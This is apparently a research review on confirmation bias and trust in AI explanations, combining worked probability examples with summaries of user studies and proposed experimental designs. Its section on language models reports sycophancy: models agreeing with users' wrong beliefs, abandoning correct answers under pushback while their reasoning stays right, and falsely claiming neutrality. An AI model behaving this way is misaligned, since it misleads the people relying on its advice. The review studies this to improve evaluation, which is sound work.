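Suppose a property expert is 90% sure that a balcony adds €500 per square metre and 10% sure that it takes €500 off, so her best estimate is +€400. The system shows the right figure 75% of the time and the opposite figure otherwise. If it shows +€500, she should become 96% sure that she was right and raise her estimate to €464, which is 64% of the way to the system's figure. If it shows −€500, she should still be 75% sure that she was right and lower her estimate to €250, which is only 17% of the way to the system's figure. The next table compares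 her, and a colleague who is 60% sure, with the experts in the experiment.

| | Explanation conflicts | Explanation confirms |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased expert, 60% sure | moves 44% of the way | moves 55% of the way |
| Unbiased expert, 90% sure | moves 17% of the way | moves 64% of the way |
| Bauer and colleagues' experts, low confidence | weight 0.34 | weight 0.45 |
| Bauer and colleagues' experts, high confidence | weight 0.15 | weight 0.45 |

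The numbers in the upper half depend on the assumptions, and the weights in the lower half come from a regression, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they show the same pattern. An unbiased expert responds more to explanations that confirm her belief, especially if she is confident in it. Bauer and colleagues took the effect of confidence as further evidence of confirmation bias, but careful reasoning about a fallible system would produce the same effect. Their experts may still have been biased, but showing this would require knowing how reliable the experts thought the system was.

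The experts also applied what they had learned too widely. At the end, they priced an apartment in Chemnitz, a city that has a very different housing market and that the system had no data on. In a district with few Green voters, those who had seen explanations for Frankfurt and Cologne estimated an average of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 for those who had seen only predictions. After a user has seen a few charts, some of their reasons may have come from the system. In experiments on reason match, researchers who want to know a user's own reasons therefore have to record them before showing the first chart.

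### Less checking when the system agrees

Users may also examine an explanation less closely when they already agree with the output. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. The 283 people in their analysis each judged 15 students. For each student, they made a first choice from a table of data, then a final choice after seeing the AI's suggestion. One group got no explanation, and the others saw the same feature weights, presented as highlighting in the table, a bar chart or text. When the AI's suggestion matched their first choice, participants spent 54% as long on their final choice as when it didn't.

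Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one of the explanations, telling participants to choose the incorrect answer. Of those who passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed the instruction. In all of these cases, the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. The researchers had planned to use the instruction to identify careless participants, but came to think that people had no reason to read an explanation of something they already believed.

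The evidence for that is incomplete. None of the cases where the AI disagreed contained a hidden instruction, so we don't know how many people would have noticed one there. The case that did contain one was also the easiest of the set, and everyone who saw the instruction had already chosen the right answer. Reading doesn't explain all of the difference in time, because participants with no explanation also took about half as long when the AI agreed. They may have needed the extra time after disagreement to decide whether to change their minds.

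Spending less time on cases where the AI agrees can be sensible, because someone with limited time will find more mistakes by checking the disagreements. Participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time, and the AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. If their errors were independent, the AI was wrong in about 16% of the cases where it agreed with participants and 41% of those where it disagreed. The drawback is that errors shared by the participant and the AI go uncorrected. On the same assumption, both were wrong in about 9% of all cases, but participants abandoned an answer that the AI had confirmed in only 0.68% of cases.

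### Explanations that persuade people who disagree

When the AI disagreed with participants in Spillner and colleagues' study, text explanations multiplied the odds that they would switch to its answer by about 6.5, and bar charts by about 4.9, compared with no explanation. Both figures are very uncertain (the interval for text runs from 2 to 22), but both suggest that explanations made switching more likely. If confirmation bias were the main influence on how people read explanations, an explanation for an unwelcome output should do little to persuade them, which fits the police officers' responses but not these results.

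The explanations did much less to help participants tell good advice from bad. Across all groups, participants switched in 48% of disagreements when the AI was right and in 34% when it was wrong. This gives a RAIR of 48% and an RSR of 66%, totalling 114%, the same as in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed. People with no experience of AI who read text explanations switched 77% of the time when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. They had become more willing to accept advice, but could barely tell whether it was right. People with AI experience did better with the same text, switching 51% of the time when the AI was right and 37% when it was wrong.

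Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, found a similar effect in hiring. They asked 218 people to rate six job applicants using their CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw explanations. The explanations made little difference to how closely participants followed the accurate scores, but participants who saw them stayed closer to the wrong scores than those who didn't. The researchers had expected explanations to make the errors easier to spot.

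Participants trusted the accurate scores more, and Hunsicker and colleagues attribute this to expectations. In their account, a person reads the CV, forms an impression of the applicant, and loses trust if the score doesn't fit. Once they had accounted for how far the scores violated participants' expectations, accuracy had no further effect on stated trust. Trust followed agreement, but it was largely deserved here because the scores that clashed with a sensible reading of the CV were the wrong ones. The analysis gives weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers measured expectation violations but did not vary them separately. They had also planned to test whether perceived competence explained the effect, and gave expectation violations this central role only after collecting the data.

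These studies may be compatible with the police study, because police officers judging a familiar kind of case may have had firmer opinions than people predicting the careers of students they didn't know. The property experts also gave conflicting explanations more weight when they were less sure of themselves. This is still a guess, since none of the studies varied the strength of people's opinions while keeping the task the same.

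### First impressions of the system

A user's trust may also depend on how the system performed early on. Suppose the loan officer is 80% sure of each of her initial judgements, and a new system agrees with her on the first three applications. If she initially thought the system equally likely to be good or poor, she should now be 76% sure that it is good. If it had disagreed all three times, she should be only 12% sure. Two officers with these different early experiences could therefore react very differently to the same chart on the fourth application, even if both agree with the output and neither is biased.

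After three agreements and three disagreements, in any order, an unbiased officer should be 31% sure that the system is good. If officers who saw the agreements first trust it more, they have given their first impression too much weight, much as Agnew and colleagues' participants did with financial advisers.

An experimenter can separate the effect of a first impression from the effect of agreement with the user by randomising the order of the cases. A first impression should raise or lower trust in all later outputs, including those that contradict the user, whereas the effect of agreement should vary from case to case.

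### How much of this is bias?

None of the four studies in the table could both compare participants with an unbiased user and isolate the effect of the explanation.

| Study | Opinion recorded first | Confidence recorded first | Right answer known | Group without explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | No, inferred from later decisions | No | No | Yes |
| Bauer and colleagues, apartments | Yes | Yes | For prices, but not for each attribute's effect | Yes |
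| Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Spillner and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The finding that people trust AI outputs more when they agree with them is well supported, because studies have found it among psychologists and police officers and in different kinds of task. However, it is weaker evidence of bias than the other findings. The evidence that people check outputs less when they agree with them comes mainly from one exploratory analysis, and checking less is sometimes a sensible use of time.

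Investors tended to overrule favourable predictions about competitive borrowers, which is the best evidence of an error that an unbiased user would not make. They already distrusted such borrowers, so this suggests confirmation bias, but they may have reacted just as strongly to any long bar in the explanation. Bauer and colleagues could have tested this by showing some investors an equally long bar for a characteristic they had no opinion about.

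## Written explanations from language models and ways to reduce misplaced trust

Most experiments in the last section used charts and feature weights to explain outputs. Suppose the bank instead gives the loan officer a language model, which predicts that the man will default and explains why in three fluent paragraphs about his debt and new job. If it had predicted repayment, it could have written equally fluent paragraphs about his salary and clean payment record. If the officer had typed her own opinion into the chat first, the model might have written in support of it.

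Feature weights come from a fixed calculation, so they sometimes look odd, which may alert the officer to a mistake. But if a language model argues equally well for right and wrong answers, she learns nothing about this applicant from the quality of its argument.

Written explanations from language models could raise users' trust by persuading them to accept an output, whatever they thought beforehand, or by confirming what they already believed. Researchers can detect persuasion by comparing people who see explanations with people who don't, but to detect confirmation bias they also need people's initial judgements. The experiments below mostly test persuasion.

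### Displayed reasoning and knowledge the AI lacks

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested persuasion on 752 people who played hiring managers. Participants studied ten past hiring decisions, then judged candidates from ratings of their education and experience. They made a first decision alone and a final one after seeing a language model's recommendation.

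After 20 candidates, participants also received a rating of each candidate's personality fit, as if they had met the candidate in person. The experimenters told them that the AI didn't have this rating. The new rating counted for more than either of the other two in the formula that determined the right answer, so people who had it could be more accurate than the AI. The loan officer is in a similar position when she has phoned the employer and learnt that the man has lost his job.

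One group saw only the recommendations. A second group also saw one line of reasoning leading to each recommendation, and a third group saw three.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that match the AI, without personality fit | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Final decisions that match the AI, with personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

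Chen and colleagues found that participants who saw reasoning followed the AI more often, even when they had important information that it lacked. They found no difference between brief and extensive reasoning, although earlier persuasion research had suggested that longer arguments would be more convincing.

The increases look small because the percentages include candidates on whom the participant and the AI already agreed. Suppose participants' first decisions matched the AI's recommendation 70% of the time, and they never changed a decision that matched. A rise from 77.3% to 81.7% would mean they switched to the AI's answer in 39% of disagreements instead of 24%.

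Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning made participants use less of their own knowledge. The smaller gains in accuracy only partly support this. Each gain is the difference between a group's accuracy with and without personality fit. Without fit, the AI was the better judge and seeing its reasoning made participants modestly more accurate, so the groups that saw reasoning had less left to gain. Still, participants should have relied less on the AI once they knew more than it did, and those who saw reasoning reduced their reliance less.

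Because participants made a first decision, researchers could also use the experiment to look for confirmation bias. But the percentages above don't separate candidates on whom the AI agreed with the participant from those on whom it disagreed, so they show only persuasion.

### Whether written reasoning helps users spot wrong answers

Palod and colleagues also tested persuasion, using exam problems that participants could rarely solve themselves. Each of 125 people judged whether eight answers from a language model were right, and four were wrong. The experimenters divided participants into five equal groups. One saw only the answers. Another also saw the model's reasoning trace, the raw text it generated before answering, and a third saw a summary of the trace. The last two groups saw explanations that a different model had written afterwards. The fourth group's explanations argued for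 the answer, and the fifth group's argued both for and against it.

In the table, d′ and c come from applying the earlier signal detection formulas to each group's average acceptance rates.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
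| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning traces made participants readier to accept answers in general, but they also seem to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted right answers 21 percentage points more often than wrong ones, the same difference as for two-sided explanations, compared with 6 points for people who saw only answers. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest in the group that saw no explanation. These results don't fully fit the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong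 ones.

Even this is uncertain, because a 15-point gap between two of these differences could easily arise by chance when each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers.

Participants' ratings of an explanation were a poor indicator of its faithfulness. In 83% of cases, they said that one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for traces, even though another model had written the arguments after the AI had answered. When participants called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. However, they gave these ratings after judging the answers, so they may have called some traces unhelpful because they had already rejected the answer.

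Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and most also saw an explanation written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The researchers expected participants' accuracy to fall as the explanations became more persuasive, but it did not differ detectably between the groups. People who saw explanations followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Participants saw the prediction before giving any answer of their own, so this study also tested persuasion.

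*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another test of persuasion, found that explanations helped people answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. When participants saw only the AI's answers, they agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and found the correct answer to 27.5% of the questions that the AI got wrong. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%, and overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. These rates imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone.

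The LSAT result may differ because a reasoning question contains most of what a reader needs to check an argument about it. A reader can compare each step with the question and find any that don't follow. Someone predicting a student's grades can't check whether poor health outweighs long hours of study, so she has to judge the explanation mostly by how convincing it sounds.

### Explanations and evidence in fact-checking

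Showing the evidence behind an explanation also makes it easier to check. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 people to assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Participants saw each verdict and the AI's stated certainty, and could click to open the two documents the AI had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the AI's level of certainty, and a third only a sentence restating the verdict and certainty.

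In this test of persuasion, the type of explanation had no detectable effect on trust or on how often participants accepted wrong verdicts.

| Explanation | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 0.98 |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 1.03 |
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 0.98 |

Participants in all three groups were fairly good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected them from over-reliance. The experiment can't confirm this, because it had no group that saw the explanations without the evidence.

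Participants who reported more trust in the AI said they used its explanations more often (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less often (−0.29). These correlations don't establish that explanations build trust or that evidence makes people more critical, because they can't show which came first. People who already distrusted the AI may have turned to the documents for that reason. Or people may have read the documents, found that they contradicted the verdict, and then trusted the AI less, which would be reasonable when half the verdicts were wrong. Participants described both in their comments. A general suspicion of technology could also have lowered trust and increased checking without either affecting the other.

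Seeing explanations probably caused people to open fewer documents. The experimenters assigned participants to groups at random, and 83% of those without explanations opened all the documents, compared with 57% of those who saw explanations of the verdict and 55% of those who saw explanations of the uncertainty. There is no sign that opening fewer documents made people worse at spotting wrong verdicts, so some may have found what they needed in the explanation and one document.

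The correlations with trust also need checking. Across all participants, trust correlated positively with how often they followed the AI (0.43), but within each of the three groups the correlation was negative (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). This could happen if the groups differed greatly in both trust and reliance, but they did not differ detectably in either, so at least one set of figures is probably wrong. The 0.43 cited in the earlier discussion of questionnaires came from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a thesis that reports the same experiment and figures, so it does not independently support them.

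### Explanations adapted to the user's opinion

In the cases discussed so far, the AI had no information about what the user thought. In a chat, users often say what they think, and language models tend to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an earlier study in which simple statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families.

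A user's stated opinion can affect the content of a model's answer as well as its tone. According to *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), the opinion enters the model's computation several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and biases what it retrieves.

Agreement from such a model is weaker evidence. Suppose the loan officer is 80% sure that the man will default and says so before asking for the model's prediction. Suppose also that the model agrees with 95% of her right opinions and 64% of her wrong ones. In 1,000 such cases, it will agree with her in 760 of the 800 where she is right and 128 of the 200 where she is wrong, so its agreement should make her 86% sure. Agreement from a model that made its prediction independently and was right 80% of the time should make her 94% sure. A matching reason is also weaker evidence. If she mentions the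 man's debt and the model then cites it, the model may have taken the reason from her message.

This research is closer to a test of confirmation than the experiments above, because the model supports a view the user already holds. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* summarises earlier studies in which people who talked to sycophantic models became more certain and more extreme in their attitudes. In conflicts with other people, they became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) adds that more agreement does not always produce more trust, because the effect depends on the task and on how the model expresses agreement.

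Higher trust in a sycophantic model is not enough to show confirmation bias. An unbiased user who didn't know that the model adapts its answers to her opinion would also trust it more when it agreed, because she would mistakenly treat its answer as independent of hers. An experimenter could test for bias by telling some participants beforehand that the model had seen their opinion. Unbiased participants would then give its agreement less weight.

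Users might be able to tell from a model's written reasoning that it has given in to them, but studies disagree about how often this is possible. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, sycophancy nearly always appeared in the reasoning and the final answer together. The rates of sycophancy in the two differed by an average of only 1.39 percentage points after one message and 0.77 over several. By contrast, *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that when users kept objecting to a right answer from a model that was strong at reasoning, the most common failure was for the reasoning to stay correct while the final answer became wrong.

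A careful reader could catch the second kind of failure, because the reasoning supports a different answer from the one the model gives. But a user who pressed for the wrong answer may not read closely enough to see the contradiction, because the model now agrees with her. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people spent only about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them.

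Users cannot rely on a model's assurance that it is neutral. *SWAY* (2026) cites research in which sycophantic responses changed users' moral decisions even when the models explicitly claimed to be reasoning neutrally. As a simple precaution, users can ask for the model's answer before telling it their own.

### Two-sided explanations

If a model can argue for any answer, designers can also have it argue against its own. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 57.3% of the answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. A remedy should help people tell right answers from wrong ones in this way, rather than just make them more suspicious.

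Two-sided explanations improved both rates, and summaries of the reasoning trace also did, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues describe two-sided explanations as the only kind that improved both. People told right answers from wrong ones about equally well with reasoning traces and with two-sided explanations. The main difference was that they accepted more answers with traces. Which is better depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, both groups correctly judged 60.4% of the answers. If 95% of the answers had been right and people had accepted right and wrong ones at the same rates as in the experiment, they would have misjudged 33% with two-sided explanations and 26% with traces.

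The benefit may also depend on what the user knows. Among participants who thought they could solve a problem given more time, false trust was lowest with two-sided explanations (36%, compared with 41% for traces). Among those who said they couldn't solve it, false trust was slightly lower with traces (44%, compared with 46%). These subgroups are small, so the differences may not be real.

The experiment doesn't show whether two-sided explanations reduce confirmation bias, because few participants had a firm belief about the answers. A loan officer who already expects a borrower to default could accept the arguments for default and look for flaws in the arguments against it. In the experiment by Lord and colleagues, students reported stronger views after seeing evidence on both sides.

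### Debiasing strategies and explanation formats

Ha and Kim (2024), in *Improving Trust in AI with Mitigating Confirmation Bias*, tried to reduce confirmation bias by combining four debiasing strategies with three types of explanation. They gave each participant one combination. Text explanations led to more trust than visual ones and particularly helped people who made quick decisions. Giving people information in advance reduced their bias.

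People can trust text explanations more without being better at telling whether the AI is right. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, people with no AI experience who read text explanations switched to the AI's answer almost as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

Giving people information in advance is more promising, but it could lower the bias score without reducing bias. If the officer already knows exactly how accurate the system is, its agreement with her should no longer change her trust in it, as the earlier calculations showed. The difference between her trust after agreement and after disagreement would then shrink even if she had never been biased. It would also shrink if the information made her distrust every output. Comparing how often people accept right and wrong outputs, separately for outputs that agree and disagree with them, would show whether the information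 helps them tell right outputs from wrong ones.

### Evidence about the user's own hypothesis

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is dead, long live explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support*, proposes that in many cases the system should give evidence for and against an answer the user suggests, instead of recommending one itself. The user can then ask about other answers until she is ready to decide. In the loan officer's case, the system would list the evidence for and against default, and do the same for repayment if she asked.

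Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one answer, and that explanations usually make this worse by justifying that answer. Skilled decision-makers tend to start with a few likely answers and look for evidence for and against each, so he wants systems to support that process. He intends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

Miller's paper proposes an approach but doesn't test it, so it doesn't show whether the approach improves people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. His argument relies partly on research into cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. Miller reports that this slightly reduced over-reliance on wrong recommendations but did not significantly improve performance. That could happen if people became warier of right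 advice as well as wrong. Participants also liked these methods least.

Withholding the recommendation prevents the officer from following wrong advice, but also from benefiting from right advice. In the earlier example with 100 applications, she was right 70% of the time on her own and the system was right 80% of the time. Evidence without a recommendation would have to raise her accuracy by ten percentage points to match always following the system.

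The approach could also increase confirmation bias if it lets the user choose what to examine. An officer who expects default may ask only about default, then give more weight to the evidence for it. Showing her evidence about every possible answer, whether or not she asks, would prevent her from skipping any answer, but she could still weigh the evidence unfairly.

RAIR and RSR can't measure whether the approach works, since both require a recommendation that the user can follow or reject. An experimenter could instead compare participants' final accuracy with that of people who receive recommendations, and check whether participants abandon their first judgement more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If they abandon it equally often, the evidence has made them less sure of themselves without helping them find their mistakes.

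## Designing a study that detects confirmation bias

None of the four studies compared earlier both isolated the effect of an explanation and measured participants against an unbiased user. An experimenter who wants to do both has to measure participants' beliefs before showing them anything from the system, because its outputs and charts can change those beliefs.

### Before participants see the output

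For each case, participants should give their own answer and the percentage chance that it is right. A rating from 1 to 7 isn't enough, because the benchmark requires a probability and a 5 could mean 60% or 80%. If there are several possible answers, participants should divide 100% among them. *Belief Updating under AI Advice*, a registered plan for an experiment, specifies this method for five possible treatments, one of them right, with participants paid according to the accuracy of their percentages.

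Payment should depend equally on the probability estimates participants give before and after they see the AI's output. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) did this in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* with 377 people, who estimated the chance that the person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation, and could then revise their estimate. One of each participant's estimates, equally likely to be from before or after the recommendation, determined their chance of a $6 bonus.

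Before they see the first chart, participants also need to say which facts they consider important. Asking them to rank the facts once for the whole task is less intrusive than asking about every case.

People may become attached to a first judgement once they have recorded it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, suspected this when participants rarely changed their answers after seeing an AI's advice. An experimenter can test for this by showing another group the AI's output straight away and comparing the two groups' final decisions.

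Finally, the benchmark depends on how accurate participants think the system is. Kovach and colleagues point out that without further assumptions there is no single unbiased response to a system of unknown reliability. They told half their participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but at the end this group estimated its accuracy at 68% on average, almost the same as the 67% estimated by those who had been told nothing. Experimenters should therefore state the accuracy and also ask participants what they believe it is.

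The AI's stated accuracy must also be true. Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, discusses an experiment that led participants to expect an AI with 85% accuracy, then tested them with one that was right 58% of the time. He is reluctant to call people biased for acting on information designed to deceive them.

### The trap in tasks with two answers

Ideally, the experimenter would independently vary whether the system agrees with the user, whether the system is right, and whether the user was right at first. This is impossible when there are only two possible answers, because any two of these factors determine the third.

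| | System agrees | System disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| System right | User was right | User was wrong |
| System wrong | User was wrong | User was right |

Suppose the loan officer accepts more of the system's wrong outputs when they agree with her. The wrong outputs that agree with her all concern applicants she had misjudged, while the others concern applicants she had judged correctly. The applicants she misjudged may have had misleading files that would make a wrong output convincing to anyone, in which case agreement might have played no part in her decision.

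Randomly choosing whether the system agrees with a participant on half the cases doesn't solve this, because the system will then be right only about 50% of the time, however accurate she is. If she is right about 70 of 100 applicants, for example, the system will be right in about 35 of the 50 cases where it agrees with her and 15 of the 50 where it disagrees. The experimenter then can't truthfully describe the system as a good one.

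### Adding a third answer

With three possible answers, such as default, late repayment and full repayment, the officer and the system can both be wrong without agreeing. The experimenter can then take applicants the officer misjudged and compare wrong outputs that match the officer's answer with wrong outputs that don't. The officer and the system are both wrong in every case, so only their agreement varies. Correct outputs don't allow this comparison, because the officer is also correct whenever her answer matches one.

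The drawback is that many real decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, have only two answers. The experimenter must also wait for the participant's first answer before choosing the output, so the "system" is a script with a prepared explanation for each answer.

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, built such a script to study self-diagnosis. Their 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and heard a recorded recommendation with a short explanation. The recommendation confirmed their choice in a random half of the cases and contradicted it in the other half. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the cases where the system contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Their confidence rose by 0.96 points after agreement and fell by 0.09 after contradiction.

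An unbiased person could also show this lopsided change in confidence, which Röthlingshöfer and colleagues call the clearest sign of confirmation bias. They reason that an even-handed person would lose about as much confidence after contradiction as she gains after agreement. But suppose she is 60% sure of one diagnosis and gives the other two 20% each, and that the system is right 75% of the time, with its errors divided equally between the two wrong answers. If it agrees with her, she should become 90% sure. If it recommends one of the others, she should be 60% sure of that diagnosis, 30% sure of her own and 10% sure of the third. She should then switch, with the same confidence in her new answer as she had in her old one.

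The results are harder to interpret for participants who kept their diagnosis after contradiction. Their confidence fell by only 0.36 points, whereas an unbiased person confident enough to keep her answer would often lose more confidence from contradiction than she would gain from agreement. If she started at 80%, for example, she would fall to 53% after contradiction and rise to 96% after agreement. The small drop may be a sign of bias, but the people who kept their answers probably also had the lowest opinion of the system. The study can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because it recorded no probabilities and did not score any diagnosis as correct.

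### Keeping the recommendation fixed

Another solution is to keep the output the same and vary only the reasons. Two loan officers who both expect an applicant to default, and who both think debt matters most, see the same prediction of default. One of them, chosen at random, sees a chart that ranks debt first, and the other sees a chart that ranks the applicant's postcode first. Both officers agree with the prediction, and it is equally correct for both, so on average any difference in trust comes from whether the chart's top reason matches their own.

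At least one of the charts has to be made up, so participants are not judging a real explanation of a real system. A match can also be good evidence if participants believe the charts are faithful. To address this, the experimenter can give participants practice cases with feedback, in which matches are equally common for right and wrong outputs. An unbiased participant would learn to ignore matches.

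Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated recommendations from reasons in a study of everyday dilemmas. A questionnaire first measured the values of 121 people. Each of them then read eight dilemmas, with replies from three AI advisors, and chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision. One dilemma was whether to attend a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a presentation at work. Someone who values caring for others above achievement would have seen these replies:

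| Advisor shares | Recommendation and reason | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it will strengthen your reputation | 29% |
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because friendships last longer if you don't overextend yourself | 40% |

People most often chose the advisor that appealed to their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. A simple preference for agreement would not produce this result. But people may want to hear the other side without believing it, so their choice of advisor is weak evidence about trust.

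It is also unclear whether shared reasons affected the result. The advisor missing from the table would have shared neither this person's decision nor her reasons, telling her to stay at home because a good presentation would help her career. Park and colleagues wrote such replies but didn't show them. If this advisor had been as popular as the one that shared only her reasons, the opposing recommendation alone would have attracted people. The study's only direct test of reasons compares the two advisors that recommended going. Their popularity differed by 1.9 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

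The dilemmas had no right answers, so the study can't show whether anyone trusted an advisor too much. The researchers also inferred what participants would do themselves from the questionnaire instead of asking them. That inference is unreliable for someone who values friendship and achievement about equally.

But their check on the materials is worth copying. They had 42 people read the replies without knowing which value each one was meant to express. They kept a reply only if readers identified its recommendation and value at least 85% of the time, and if readers who held that value did so no more than 5% better or worse than readers who didn't. Without this check, people who agree with an explanation might find it more convincing because it is clearer to them.

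### Teaching people different beliefs

In both of these designs, participants bring their own beliefs. Officers who think that debt predicts default may differ from those who don't in experience, training or ability, and any of these could affect how they read a chart. To rule this out, the experimenter has to assign beliefs at random, as Darley and Gross did when they showed students videos of the same girl in different neighbourhoods.

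Participants' prior beliefs are easiest to control with a subject nobody knows anything about. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) had participants consider recommendations of recipes and medicines for aliens, so that they couldn't draw on prior knowledge. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) also used alien patients. González and colleagues mention invented subjects as an effective way to control for belief bias. The two alien studies used invented subjects to remove prior beliefs, but an experimenter can then teach participants new ones.

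For example, a random half of the participants might learn from practice cases that green spots are a sign of an alien disease, while the other half learn that a fast pulse is a sign of it. Everyone then sees the same patients, outputs and charts. If a patient has green spots and a slow pulse, an output of "ill" fits what the first half learned and contradicts what the second half learned.

The rule about two answers still applies, since only one half of the participants can be right about this patient. But chance decided which half was right, so neither ability nor the difficulty of the case can explain why one half trusts the output more.

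Other researchers have taught beliefs in similar ways. In *The Language of Generalization* (2016), 160 people read about substances that might make animals sleepy or plants grow tall. They saw different tables of invented "previous results", and the researchers then measured their beliefs to check that the tables had influenced them. In *The Influence of Initial Beliefs on Judgments of Probability*, Yu and Lagnado (2012) accurately told one group what a slot machine could pay out, and told another group that higher prizes were also possible. Both groups then sampled from the same machine.

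Participants in a study about alien medicine have held their beliefs about it for less than an hour, and have never acted on them or defended them. *Causal Illusions in the Service of Political Attitudes* criticises experiments on fictitious medicines because it is unclear whether people would treat beliefs that matter to them the same way they treat such new ones. An invented drug may not be completely unfamiliar either. *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality* notes that people may expect it to work because they know that drugs generally do.

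| Design | What the experimenter randomises | What it costs in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more answers | The output | Many real decisions have two answers, and a script replaces the system |
| Fixed recommendation | The chart | Some of the charts are made up |
| Taught beliefs | The user's belief | The subject is invented, and the beliefs are new and shallow |

An experimenter with enough money could teach participants a belief to test whether agreement with it causes bias, then use one of the other designs with loan officers to see whether the effect is similar in real work.

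### Control groups

Each of these designs needs the two control groups discussed earlier, one that sees outputs without explanations and one that sees uninformative explanations.

In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 people to predict strokes, rain and whether water was safe to drink, with help from a system that made its predictions at random and was right half the time. Some participants also saw uninformative explanations that an algorithm had written to justify these predictions, for example that 86% of people with similar values on certain features had a low risk of stroke.

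Explanations roughly doubled the odds that participants would switch to the system's answer when it disagreed with theirs (odds ratio 2.18, interval 1.04 to 4.56). Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust.

Sadeghi and colleagues also found that participants were much more confident in their final answer when the system had agreed with them (odds ratio 9.9), and they call this confirmation bias. But an unbiased person who expected the system to be better than chance would also have become more confident. The system was in fact guessing, so its agreement didn't justify any extra confidence, but participants had no way of knowing this.

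The study's data can also be used to test whether explanations strengthen the effect of agreement. The odds ratio for agreement was 9.9 without explanations and about 6.5 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.093). If anything, explanations raised confidence more when the system disagreed. The paper's discussion nevertheless suggests that explanations may strengthen the effect.

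In the 2023 study by Spillner and colleagues, 80 people guessed whether each of ten old Eurovision songs had come first or last. An AI then gave its predictions, half of them wrong. One group also saw "bogus" explanations. To make these, the researchers picked a line of the lyrics at random and asked ChatGPT to explain why that line had influenced the prediction most.

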